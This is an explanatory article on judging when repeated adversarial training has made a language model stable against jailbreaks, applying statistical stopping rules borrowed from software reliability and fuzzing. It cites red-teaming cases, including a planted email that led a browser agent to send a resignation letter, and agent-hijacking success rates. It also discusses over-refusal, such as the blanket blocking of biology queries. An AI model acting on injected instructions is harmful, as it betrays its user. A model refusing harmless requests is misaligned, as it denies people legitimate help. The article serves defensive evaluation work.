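# When to stop: judging whether repeated adversarial training has made a language model stable against jailbreaks

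## The train-and-patch cycle and what it means to finish one

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse dangerous requests, such as how to write ransomware or grow a deadly pathogen. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help anyway. Developers search for jailbreaks in their own models (a practice known as red teaming), train the model to resist the ones that worked, and then attack the retrained model to find any that still work. Repeating this over several rounds is called a train-and-patch cycle. The cycle has no natural end, so developers need evidence to decide when the model is stable enough to release.

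### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and where the safeguards sit

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as an attack by a system's primary user, meant to get around restrictions on the model's output. A prompt injection is text from someone else that makes the model follow instructions that person isn't entitled to give. It is often hidden in something the model reads while working for its user, such as a web page or a file. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an example that the company's automated attacker found against Atlas, a browser with a built-in AI agent. The attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

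Developers run the same cycle against jailbreaks and prompt injections, though a successful injection is often easier to recognise. They can check whether an injection made the model send a resignation letter, but they have to use judgement to decide whether an answer about chemistry was harmful.

Developers can defend a model through safety training, which adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it refuses harmful requests. They can also leave the model unchanged and add a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that screens inputs and outputs and blocks what looks forbidden. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Fable is the one with classifiers added. Developers generally want both kinds of defence, and Anthropic lists classifiers alongside safety training,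 access controls and offline monitoring.

Any claim that a cycle is finished has to specify which of these it covers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first classifiers cut the model's jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Anyone who obtained that model's parameters could run it without the classifiers, and the success rate would return to 86%.

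### One round, step by step

In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a full cycle, run largely by software on four models. It is a good worked example, partly because of how the cycle ended.

A round starts with a list of what the model must not do. Zheng and colleagues took theirs from the training portion of WildJailbreak, an existing collection of requests. For a commercial developer, the list is a policy decision, and often an awkward one. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its Fable 5 model into four classes: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign tasks such as debugging. "Dual use" means work that serves both attackers and defenders. The rest of the round depends on where those lines fall, because an attack that extracts something not on the list will not count as a failure.

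The attacks come next. *ReSI* used three automated methods that turned requests from the list into attacks, in some cases adapting to the model's replies. The record should also include what the attackers knew. NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the system, including its parameters, from black-box attackers, who know almost nothing about its internals. A model that withstands black-box attackers may still fail against white-box ones.

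At this scale, another language model usually judges the results, and this judge is a weak point. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, had two judges from different model families grade the replies of 21 models. The judges gave very similar figures for refusals of harmless requests but differed substantially over which replies were harmful, the measure that matters most here. Automated attackers can also learn to exploit the judge. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, found that an attacker trained only to earn "unsafe" verdicts can drift towards prompts whose answers score as harmful but no longer address the original request. The grading produces an attack success rate, which in *ReSI* is the share of test requests or behaviours on which an attack worked.

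The successful attacks become training material. Training on them alone risks damaging the model's other abilities, so *ReSI* can mix in general tasks, such as maths problems with worked solutions, and replay examples from earlier safety training. A developer may instead retrain a classifier, or combine several responses. OpenAI uses attacks on Atlas to retrain the agent and to update its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the model.

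Before a retrained model replaces the old one, the developer should rerun the old attacks on it, because a patch for one failure can reopen another. This is possible only if someone has kept those attacks in usable form. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute advise programmes that collect jailbreak reports to make the reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance with unique IDs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. The developer also tests the new model on harmless requests to see whether it has begun refusing them.

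Zheng and colleagues turned their checks into a gate with three conditions. Write M₀ for the model before the first round, Mₜ for the current one and M′ for the retrained candidate. The candidate passes if:

- attack success rate of M′ < attack success rate of Mₜ, on requests kept out of training;
- harmless requests answered by M′ ≥ harmless requests answered by M₀ − ε;
- instruction-following score of M′ ≥ instruction-following score of M₀ − ε.

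Here ε is a small tolerance. Comparing with M₀ in the last two lines is sensible because, if the comparison were with the previous round, a model could get worse by ε each time and be 10ε worse after ten rounds without ever failing the gate.

The best candidate that passes the gate becomes the new target, and the attackers start over. They need new attacks each time because earlier updates can introduce vulnerabilities, as *Safin-1.5* (2026) notes about the same procedure.

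For all four models, the loop ended when no new candidate passed the gate. Zheng and colleagues then tested the resulting models on the evaluation portion of WildJailbreak and with X-Teaming, an attack method that adapts over several turns of conversation and that they had not used in training.

| Model | Accepted rounds | WildJailbreak attack success, before → after | X-Teaming attack success, before → after | Harmless requests answered, before → after |
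|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 11.05% → 0.45% | 80.50% → 16.98% | 96.0% → 98.8% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 2 | 85.15% → 2.60% | 100% → 27.67% | 96.0% → 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 35.15% → 0.70% | 98.74% → 37.74% | 96.4% → 98.4% |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 2.10% → 0.35% | 64.78% → 43.40% | 88.4% → 85.6% |

These are large improvements, and they carried over to an attack the models had not been trained on. But Safin-1 had few failures on WildJailbreak before the cycle began and almost none afterwards, while X-Teaming still succeeded on more than four behaviours in ten. The *ReSI* loop stops when it finds no further improvement that it is allowed to accept. This might be because few failures remain, but it might equally be because training on the three attack methods no longer helps, or because more training would reduce helpfulness too much.

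### What "stable" can mean

The weakest claim a developer can make by calling a model stable is that no known attack works on it. Developers can test this almost completely by rerunning a file of past jailbreaks and checking that they all fail. The test is worth running, although it would be surprising if any of the jailbreaks still worked right after the model was trained on them, and the result applies only to the attacks in the file.

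In the strongest sense, a model is stable if no successful attack on it exists. Testing cannot prove this, because the possible inputs are effectively endless and a failed attempt rules out little beyond itself, while a single success refutes the claim. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once. Developers do not claim this kind of stability. OpenAI calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and Anthropic wrote in its classifier post that no AI system on the market had perfectly robust defences.

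The useful, intermediate claim is that a stated kind of attacker with a stated budget rarely succeeds. The budget may be in hours, queries, money or computing. Testing can support this claim by sampling, as a survey can support a claim about voters. The tester recruits attackers of the stated kind, gives them the budget, and counts how often they succeed. Statistics then determines how low a success rate the tester can claim from those results. This kind of claim also distinguishes between models that an absolute claim would treat alike. In the contest, attackers broke all 13 models, but they succeeded much more often against some than others, which matters to anyone choosing a model.

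Anthropic's results for its newer classifiers have roughly this form. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. (That is about half a minute per attempt, so I would not read 198,000 as the number of separate ideas anybody tried.)

The number of attempts allowed per task affects the measured success rate. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, staff tried to hijack an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet into carrying out five harmful tasks. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt per task and 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so some tasks must have been much harder than others, a difference that either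 average hides.

### Fewer failures, or weaker attackers?

Suppose the attackers find forty new jailbreaks in the first round and two in the sixth. The count depends on both how many failures there are to find and how well people are looking, so the drop alone doesn't show which one changed. The training may have worked. But the best red-teamer may have moved to another project after round three, or the attackers may still be producing variations on what succeeded in round one, which the model has since seen in training. Attacker exhaustion is a fall in discoveries caused by less effort, skill or variety among the attackers, and it can look the same on a chart as successful training.

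CAISI's work on the same Claude model shows how much results on existing and new attacks can differ. The release it tested, an October 2024 upgrade, was much more robust than its predecessor against existing hijacking attacks, the strongest of which worked 11% of the time. CAISI and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the user tasks and testing them on held-out tasks. The best of these attacks worked 81% of the time. The model was the same in both tests, so a developer who stopped at 11% would have relied on a figure that mostly reflected the age of the attacks.

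Changing the attacker can matter as much as giving the attacker time to adapt. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares human red-teamers with an automated attacker trained alongside its target models. On the same set of scenarios against GPT-5.1, the humans succeeded in 13% and the automated attacker in 84%.

Automated attackers can also run out of new attacks. Zhang and colleagues argue that attackers trained in a closed loop with one target quickly settle into similar attacks and find little that is new once their training ends. A flat discovery curve (distinct failures found, plotted against time or effort) could therefore come from a robust model or from an attacker that keeps repeating itself. This is why the X-Teaming column in the *ReSI* results is more informative than the WildJailbreak column. X-Teaming was a held-out attacker, meaning that its attacks were not used to train the defence,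 so the models had no chance to learn its patterns.

### The model that refuses everything

Making a model refuse every request is a much easier way to bring the count of jailbreaks to zero, but the model is then useless.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a defence rewarded only for safe replies to harmful requests can learn to give a generic refusal to every input. To prevent this, they mixed in harmless maths problems that earned a reward only for a correct answer. *MAGIC* (2026), which trains an attacker and a defender against each other, also addresses this in its reward, penalising the defender for refusing safe queries as well as for answering unsafe ones.

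A developer deciding when to stop has to count false refusals directly rather than infer them from the safety score. The evidence on how the two are related conflicts. Al Hasan and Biswas found practically no correlation (r = −0.03) across 21 models between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones. Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts on one benchmark and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept both figures under 1%. *Blind Refusal* (2026), however, cites a 2025 finding of a 0.89 rank correlation between safety score and over-refusal across 32 leading systems. The two studies tested different models and may have used different measures, so it is hard to say which result would hold for a new model. The count is needed either way, because a strong correlation would mean that false refusals have probably risen when the attack success rate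 falls, and no correlation would mean that the attack success rate gives no information about them.

It also matters which harmless requests they count. Anthropic reports that its newer classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but most of that traffic was presumably far from any forbidden subject. People whose work is close to one can be refused much more often. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and passed to a less capable model while it worked on a more precise classifier. The retrained classifier cut those diversions by about 85%. With the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin, this time in cybersecurity, knowing it would block some benign requests.

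That may well be the right tradeoff for a dangerous subject. But the average false-refusal rate over all traffic could be low even if the model refused almost all of a biology student's harmless questions. A claim that the cycle is finished should therefore include the false-refusal rate for harmless requests close to the forbidden ones, alongside the rate for everyday use.

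## What a period without new failures can prove

A developer who wants to end a train-and-patch cycle can usually cite either a run of attacks that all failed or a discovery curve that has flattened. Statisticians and software engineers have long had methods for quantifying such evidence, mostly for surgery, aircraft and ordinary software testing. The calculations are easy to apply to jailbreaks, though the assumptions behind them hold less well there.

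### The rule of three

Suppose testers attack a model n times, and each attack independently has the same chance p of succeeding. The chance that all n attacks fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95% upper bound on p, find the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

If p were larger than 3/n, the testers would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one success. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for their series of keyhole operations.

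After 3,000 failed attacks, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. Whether that is low enough depends on how many attacks the model will face. A public chatbot could face a million, and about 1,000 of them would succeed if the true rate were at the bound. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 3,000 trials aren't enough to show that. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million failed attacks without a success.

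The 3,000 trials also have to be independent, which red-teaming attempts rarely are. If the testers had 30 ideas and tried each in 100 wordings, and the wordings of an idea tend to fail together, they have closer to 30 independent trials. The bound is then about 10%, and it applies to the chance that a new idea works.

### Predicting a period longer than the test

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked a related question about safety-critical software: if a program has run for t₀ hours without failure, how likely is it to run for another t hours without failure?

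They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ, so the chance of getting through t hours is e^(−λt). To represent an observer who knows nothing about λ, they treated all its values as equally plausible before the test. After t₀ clean hours, the observer's belief about λ has the density t₀e^(−λt₀), which favours low rates. Averaging e^(−λt) over that belief gives:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

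When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After a thousand hours without a failure, the program has even odds of running another thousand without one, and a one-in-eleven chance of running ten thousand more. To get even odds of a billion failure-free hours, roughly the level required of the most critical systems in civil aviation, an observer would first have to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years.

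The formula works much the same way for attempts as for hours. After 3,000 failed attacks, the chance that the next million all fail is 3,000/1,003,000, or about 0.3%.

Littlewood and Strigini call it "rather unrealistic" to assume that an observer starts out this ignorant. They therefore also worked backwards, asking what the observer must have believed before a test to conclude afterwards that the program meets its requirement. In their example, the requirement is a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, and the program has run for a thousand hours without failing. In one of their solutions, the observer already gave the program a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours before the test. The test raised this to 50%, so nearly all the confidence came from the observer's prior belief.

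A long record of similar systems holding up, for example, can justify strong prior confidence. But the record on jailbreaks and prompt injections is mostly one of systems failing. In the CAISI contest, attackers broke every model.

Littlewood and Strigini still thought the argument basically right in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011). They said that the limit on what testing can establish depends on how much testing someone can do, and that readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit were mistaken. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, but this made other doubts matter more, including whether the "test oracle", the means of deciding if a result is correct, can be trusted.

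In red-teaming, a language model usually judges whether an attack succeeded. If it recognises only 60% of successful attacks, a clean run of n attempts puts a bound of 3/n on 0.6p, where p is the true attack success rate, so the bound on p rises to 5/n. This correction works only if the judge misses successful attacks at random. If it never recognises one kind of harmful answer, no number of clean trials gives any information about that kind.

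### Fitting a curve to the discoveries

Most cycles don't produce a clean run. They produce a falling number of new failures, and software engineers have models for this too. The models are called reliability-growth models, because a program becomes more reliable as people find and fix its faults. One of the best known is the Goel–Okumoto model, which Alhazmi and Malaiya (2005), in *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process*, compare with several others as a description of how people find security flaws:

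m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here m(t) is the expected number of distinct failures found by time t, a is the number that existed at the start, and b is the rate at which each one is found. The formula follows from the assumption that the discovery rate at any moment is b times the number of failures left. The curve rises quickly at first, then levels off towards a. A developer can fit it to the failures found so far to estimate a, then subtract the number already found to estimate how many remain.

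That estimate depends on several assumptions:

- **The number of failures is fixed at the start.** For a language model, a depends on how the developer groups attacks into distinct failures, because the possible wordings are effectively endless.
- **Every failure is equally easy to find.** In practice the easy ones go first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A curve can flatten because testers have used up the easy failures, with the hard ones still there.
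- **Finding one failure doesn't help anyone find another.** Ozment (2005), in *Software Security Growth Modeling*, who applied seven such models to the OpenBSD operating system, notes that one discovery often leads people straight to related flaws.
- **Developers fix each failure at once and add no new ones.**
- **Testing resembles use.** Ozment points out that many security flaws appear only when an adversary deliberately enters abnormal data.
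- **Each unit of time contains the same amount of effort.** If t is in months, every month must involve as much searching, by people of equal skill, as every other.

Littlewood and Strigini also give an example of how slowly testing improves reliability, even when a growth model fits the data. In tests of a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units after 40 failures to 1,054 after 130. Reliability improved by a factor of 3.6, while total testing time grew by a factor of almost 12.

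### When the hours fall

The assumption of equal effort is the one most relevant to attacker exhaustion, and a small example shows how misleading it can be. Suppose a model has 200 undiscovered failures. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being found in any tester-hour, so the Goel–Okumoto model holds exactly, with a = 200 and b = 0.0001 per hour. The red team works 1,000 hours in the first month, 500 in the second and 200 in the third, because its members are moving to other projects.

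The expected number of finds is 200(1 − e^(−0.1)), or 19.0, after 1,000 hours, 27.9 after 1,500 hours, and 31.3 after 1,700 hours. The differences between these totals are the expected monthly finds.

| Month | Tester-hours | Expected new failures | New failures per 1,000 hours | Failures remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 181 |
| 2 | 500 | 8.8 | 17.7 | 172 |
| 3 | 200 | 3.4 | 17.0 | 169 |

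84% of the failures remain even though monthly finds fall by 82%, from about 19 to about 3. On a chart, that fall makes the cycle look close to its end. If the developer fitted the same formula with t in months instead of hours, they would estimate a total of about 34 failures with about three left to find, when 169 are actually left.

Dividing finds by hours removes most of the apparent decline. Finds per 1,000 hours fall by only about 10%, in line with the small reduction in the number of failures. Real counts would also vary by chance. With 3.4 finds expected in the last month, the team might easily get one or six, which would be 5 or 30 per 1,000 hours. A month with so few hours can't provide a precise rate, so the developer would need to put in more hours before drawing conclusions from it.

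Hours are also an imperfect measure of effort. Ozment says that where testers can't record how long a program has run, they should count "skill-equivalent" hours. Suppose the second month had the full 1,000 hours, but newcomers did the work and had only a 1-in-50,000 chance per hour of finding each failure. They would find 3.6 failures on average, and dividing by hours would not show that the drop came from their lower skill. The developer can check for this by having the newcomers attack an earlier version of the model, whose failures are already known, and counting how many they find.

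The same problem arises with released software. Alhazmi and Malaiya proposed a model in which the discovery of flaws speeds up as an operating system gains users and slows down once a newer version replaces it. They attribute the eventual levelling-off to both "reduced attention" and a smaller pool of remaining flaws. Dates and counts alone are not enough to tell how much each contributed.

### Counting the failures seen only once

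A hundred jailbreaks that almost nobody would find could matter less than one that many people would find in an afternoon, so the number of remaining failures may be the wrong thing to estimate. Another approach is to estimate the probability that the next successful attack will be of a kind nobody has seen before.

The Good–Turing estimate approximates the chance that the next successful attack will be of a new kind. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of successful attacks. The statistician Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Turing. If testers have recorded 200 successes, and 40 of them are the only example of their kind, the next success has about a 20% chance (40/200) of being a new kind.

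This works because the 200 successes can stand in for the next one, as long as it comes from the same source. Of the 200, 160 share their kind with at least one other success. The other 40 are each the only one of their kind, so each would have been new if it had come last. The estimated chance that the next success will be of a new kind is therefore 40 in 200, or 20%.

The 20% is the chance that the next success will be of a new kind. If the 200 successes took 10,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt will succeed in a new way is about 40/10,000, or 0.4%. A developer needs to be clear about which figure a stopping decision uses, because training that makes all successes rarer can reduce the 0.4% without changing the 20%.

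With 200 successes the estimate is also rough. An appendix to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives McAllester and Ortiz's bound on the error. With N observations and 95% confidence, the error is at most 1/N + 2.42√(ln 80/N). For N = 200 this is 36 percentage points, so if the estimate is 20%, the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 56%. For N = 20,000 it is under 4 points. The bound is for the worst case and typical errors are smaller, but a developer with a few hundred successes shouldn't attach much meaning to the difference between 20% and 15%.

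Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose the same fraction for deciding when to release software after beta testing. They call it a conservative upper bound, which is true on average, but in any single test it can be lower than the true risk. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate matched or exceeded the true risk in only 53% of runs.

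### How fuzzing uses the estimate

Good–Turing has been tried most thoroughly in fuzzing, a software security method that automatically tests a program with large numbers of generated inputs. A fuzzer can run forever, so its operators have to decide when to stop it. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares them to ecologists surveying insects in a rainforest. Ecologists can't count the species they haven't seen, but they can use the species they have seen once or twice to estimate how much they are missing. *STADS* treats each generated input as a captured insect and the path it takes through the program's code as its species.

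In one example, Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on a widely used image-processing library.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs generated | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Time since last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of reachable paths already found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

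The Good–Turing estimate correctly supported continuing at 12 hours and stopping at 24, whereas the time since the last discovery alone would have suggested the opposite. Six more days of fuzzing raised the estimated share of paths found by only about two percentage points. In Böhme's data, the time since the last find also often swung by several orders of magnitude within minutes. These are good reasons to distrust "we haven't found anything new in a week" as a sign that a cycle is finished.

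The fuzzer found no crashes, but a crash would have counted as a new species, so the estimated chance of finding a new species is also an upper limit on the chance of finding a new crash. A tester can therefore choose an acceptable probability in advance and stop when the estimate falls below it.

The last row of the table comes from a different formula, which estimates the number of unseen species as roughly f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of species seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. Its results were less steady. The implied total of reachable paths fell from about 6,400 at 12 hours to 5,408 by the end of the week.

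Jailbreak testers can't directly copy the estimate used in fuzzing, because they have nothing like a code path. A fuzzer records the path each input takes through the program, so it gathers evidence even from the millions of runs that find no bug. A refused prompt gives a red-teamer much less to classify, so the estimate has to rely on successful jailbreaks, which become rarer as the model improves.

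The testers also have to define a "kind" of jailbreak. If they treat every wording as its own kind, every success is new and the estimate is 100%, but if they group all role-play attacks together, the estimate could drop to almost zero. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests a definition that suits a train-and-patch cycle, in which a failure counts as new if the fixes already in place would not have prevented it.

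Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe another counting problem. When an input reaches an unexplored part of a program, it may cover a thousand new pieces of code at once, each counted as seen once. In their example, one run raises the number of such pieces from 4 to 1,021, and the estimated "probability" rises above 10. Their fix is to count the runs that contain at least one such piece, instead of the pieces themselves. In their tests, a tester relying on the ordinary estimate would have wasted about seven times as much time before stopping. A red team could make the same mistake by recording fifty new failures when one new trick unlocked fifty forbidden requests.

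### Attackers who learn

All these methods assume that past attacks are representative of future ones. That is reasonable for a fuzzer that picks its inputs at random, but a person trying to break a model learns from each refusal and builds on the attempts that nearly worked. The chance of success can therefore rise during the test. This undermines the rule of three and the Littlewood–Strigini formula, which assume a constant rate, and the growth model, which assumes a constant b. Three thousand failed attempts by someone still learning how the model behaves are weak evidence that their next three thousand will fail.

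The Good–Turing estimate can also be misleadingly low when attackers stop exploring. If the team adds to the 200 successes with 40 one-offs by producing another 200 successes from rewordings of a single familiar trick, the estimate falls from 20% (40/200) to 10% (40/400), although the model hasn't changed. An automated attacker that has settled into one style would produce this pattern without anyone intending it.

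Many modern fuzzers are adaptive, meaning they keep the inputs that reached new code and generate further inputs from them. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that with such fuzzers the chance of discovering a particular error rises over time, and that the ordinary estimators "systematically and substantially" underestimate the residual risk. An engineer who stopped when the estimate looked acceptable might have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk.

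Researchers have since designed estimators for adaptive fuzzers, and Lee and Böhme tested three of them on eight programs. One underestimated the chance of a new discovery by at least a factor of 100 on every program. The other two, including Lee and Böhme's own improved version, overestimated it by a factor of 10 to 100 on average. Overestimating is safer, but an error that large could keep a team testing long after it might have stopped. Human red-teamers adapt in more ways than a fuzzer does, so there is little reason to expect the estimates to be more accurate for them.

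A developer can avoid part of this difficulty by treating each attacker, rather than each attempt, as one trial. Suppose 60 people, recruited separately and working alone, each get 40 hours with the model, and none of them jailbreaks it. They can adapt freely during those hours, because the only result that counts is whether each person succeeded. By the rule of three, the developer can then be 95% confident that at most 3/60, or 5%, of such people would succeed within 40 hours. The intermediate claim about stability needs this kind of evidence.

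This evidence is expensive, however, and the bound is loose. If 1,000 similar people attacked the model after release, up to about 50 might succeed, and the first to do so could tell the others how. The result also applies only to the population that the developer sampled. Böhme notes the same limit in fuzzing, where every estimate applies only to inputs that the fuzzer used can generate. CAISI's new attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from outside the population of existing attacks, so no calculation based on the old attacks could have predicted how well the new ones would work.

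### Patches change what is being tested

Even with ideal attackers, each round of retraining produces a different model, and evidence about the old version carries over only if the developer has some reason to think the update made nothing worse. Littlewood and Strigini likewise warn that a bad software fix can do unlimited harm, and the only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time without the fix causing a failure. For the rule of three, n therefore goes back to zero after each update. If a developer spreads 3,000 clean attempts evenly over six versions, the version that ships has had only 500, and its bound is 0.6% instead of 0.1%.

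Reliability growth models usually assume that fixes are perfect, or that the effects of bad fixes average out. Littlewood and Strigini write that the reliability of some large systems levels off after many fixes, because the next fix is as likely to do harm as good. Repeated adversarial training could reach the same state. Further rounds would then bring no improvement, and the developer might mistake this for a sign that few failures remain.

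Patching can also make a Good–Turing estimate out of date. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note that one bug can hide others until someone fixes it, so they treat their estimate as describing only the current state of the software. Something similar may happen with jailbreaks. While an easy one works, attackers have little reason to look for another, so it could account for most of the recorded successes and keep the estimated share of new kinds low. Once the developer patches it, those attackers will look for others, and the old estimate will no longer describe what they find.

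Li and colleagues have gone furthest in adapting these ideas to AI. Their procedure maintains an upper bound on the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure, and testing ends when the bound drops below a chosen threshold. The bound stays valid even if the developer checks it after every session. They also prove that the chance never rises as testing continues.

The proof holds only under two conditions, and a train-and-patch cycle can break both. First, test inputs must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the inputs the system will receive after release. Li and colleagues can relax this condition when testers sample differently in a known way, but a developer doesn't know how future attackers will differ from the current red team. Second, adding a failure to the record must never make a kind of failure already seen count as unseen again. Under their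 definition of "new", this condition is violated when a patch undoes an earlier one, which can happen during retraining.

To apply any of these methods to the model it will release, a developer therefore has to freeze that version and collect fresh attacks on it. If those attacks reveal a failure and the developer retrains the model to remove it, the count has to start again.

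## OpenBSD and Firefox: two vulnerability-discovery curves

Software developers have run something like a train-and-patch cycle for decades. People search a program for security flaws, developers patch the ones they learn about, and the search continues. Much of the record is public, so researchers can study whether years of searching were using up the supply of flaws.

In OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority, the rate of vulnerability discovery fell slowly over seven and a half years. In Firefox, Mozilla's web browser, the number of security fixes stayed flat throughout 2025. By April 2026, after people had begun using stronger AI models to look for vulnerabilities, the number was about twenty times its usual level.

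### Rescorla: no clear sign of a decline

Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, tried to measure whether finding and patching flaws was making software more secure. If it was, each release of a program should have yielded fewer new flaws as it aged, because fewer were left. He took records from ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, and fitted a straight line to the number of flaws found per quarter in four releases.

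| Release | Date | Flaws | Quarterly change in flaws found | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | August 1996 | 111 | +0.06 | 0.59 |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | May 1996 | 106 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | March 2000 | 39 | −0.31 | 0.17 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | August 2000 | 51 | −0.63 | 0.17 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a trend at least this strong if the true rate were constant. Researchers usually call a trend significant only if the p-value is below 0.05, and all four were well above that. Rescorla also ran a Laplace test, which checks whether discoveries are becoming more or less frequent over time. It showed a significant decline only at the end of each record, where the data were too incomplete for him to trust the result. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Pooling all the data, which he knew would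 exaggerate any decline, gave a half-life of about two and a half years.

He concluded that the data did not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which is weaker than showing that the rate was constant. The Red Hat line falls steeply, from roughly eight flaws a quarter to one or two in less than three years, but with only 51 flaws and widely varying quarterly counts, the data also fit a slight rise. A red team with 50 recorded jailbreaks would have the same difficulty.

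The question mattered to Rescorla because publishing a flaw lets attackers use it against everyone who has not yet installed the patch. That risk may be worth taking if attackers would soon have found the flaw anyway. But if the supply of flaws is so large that years of searching barely reduce it, nobody else is likely to find that particular flaw, and publishing it could do more harm than good. If the supply of jailbreaks were that large, fixing them one at a time in a train-and-patch cycle would achieve very little.

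Rescorla recognised that the discovery rate also depends on how hard people look. His only measure of effort was the number of flaws found, which was what he was trying to explain. He could say only that bug finding across all programs seemed fairly stable from 1999 to 2003.

### OpenBSD: a slow decline

Ozment and Schechter (2006) replied with better data on a single system in *Milk or Wine*. ICAT did not record when a flaw had entered a program, so Rescorla had inferred this from the earliest version listed as affected. OpenBSD's developers publish every change to its code, so Ozment and Schechter could trace each flaw by hand to the release that introduced it. They also chose OpenBSD because its developers emphasize security. If even this system showed no decline, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either.

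The study ran from 19 May 1998 to 17 November 2005 and covered fifteen versions, 2.3 to 3.7. People reported 140 vulnerabilities in that time, 87 of which (62%) were already in version 2.3 when the study began. Ozment and Schechter call these 87 "foundational". They are the ones useful for measuring depletion, because new code could not add to them. If searching was using up the supply, people should have found them less often as time went on.

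When Ozment and Schechter divided their OpenBSD study into equal halves, they counted 58 foundational flaws in the first and 28 in the second. The total, 86, is one short of the full count. The 95% confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap. Dividing the study into eighths was much less informative, because each period had so few flaws that a straight line, an exponential or an S-shaped curve could have fitted the data.

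The Laplace test also first indicated a decline by the end of the fourth year, and the result became statistically significant by the end of the sixth. Rescorla had little more than three years of data on FreeBSD 4.0 and less than three on Red Hat 7.0, so he might have missed a decline of this size in either. That explanation is weaker for Windows NT and Solaris, for which he had almost seven years of data.

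Ozment and Schechter also tried seven reliability-growth models. Only Musa's logarithmic model both fitted the data and predicted the next discovery acceptably. By its estimate, the discovery rate fell from one foundational flaw every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end, and people had found 67.6% of the foundational flaws. That would mean a total of about 129, with about 42 still in the code. This estimate needs care because the curve in a logarithmic model never levels off. Extending it from the two published rates gives roughly 50 more flaws over the next seven and a half years, and still more after that.

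The decline was slow. Half of the reported foundational flaws took more than two and a half years to find. Ozment and Schechter give 2.6 years as a lower bound on the median lifetime, because including flaws not yet found would raise it.

Some of their counting rules could have affected the result. They counted closely related flaws found within a few days of each other as one, because the statistical tests need independent discoveries. They also counted a patch from an outside supplier as one flaw even if it fixed several, and warn that this may make the supply of flaws seem to run out faster than it did. On the other hand, OpenBSD's developers had added protections that made many flaws less harmful without removing them, and the study does not count this as an improvement.

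### Did people stop looking?

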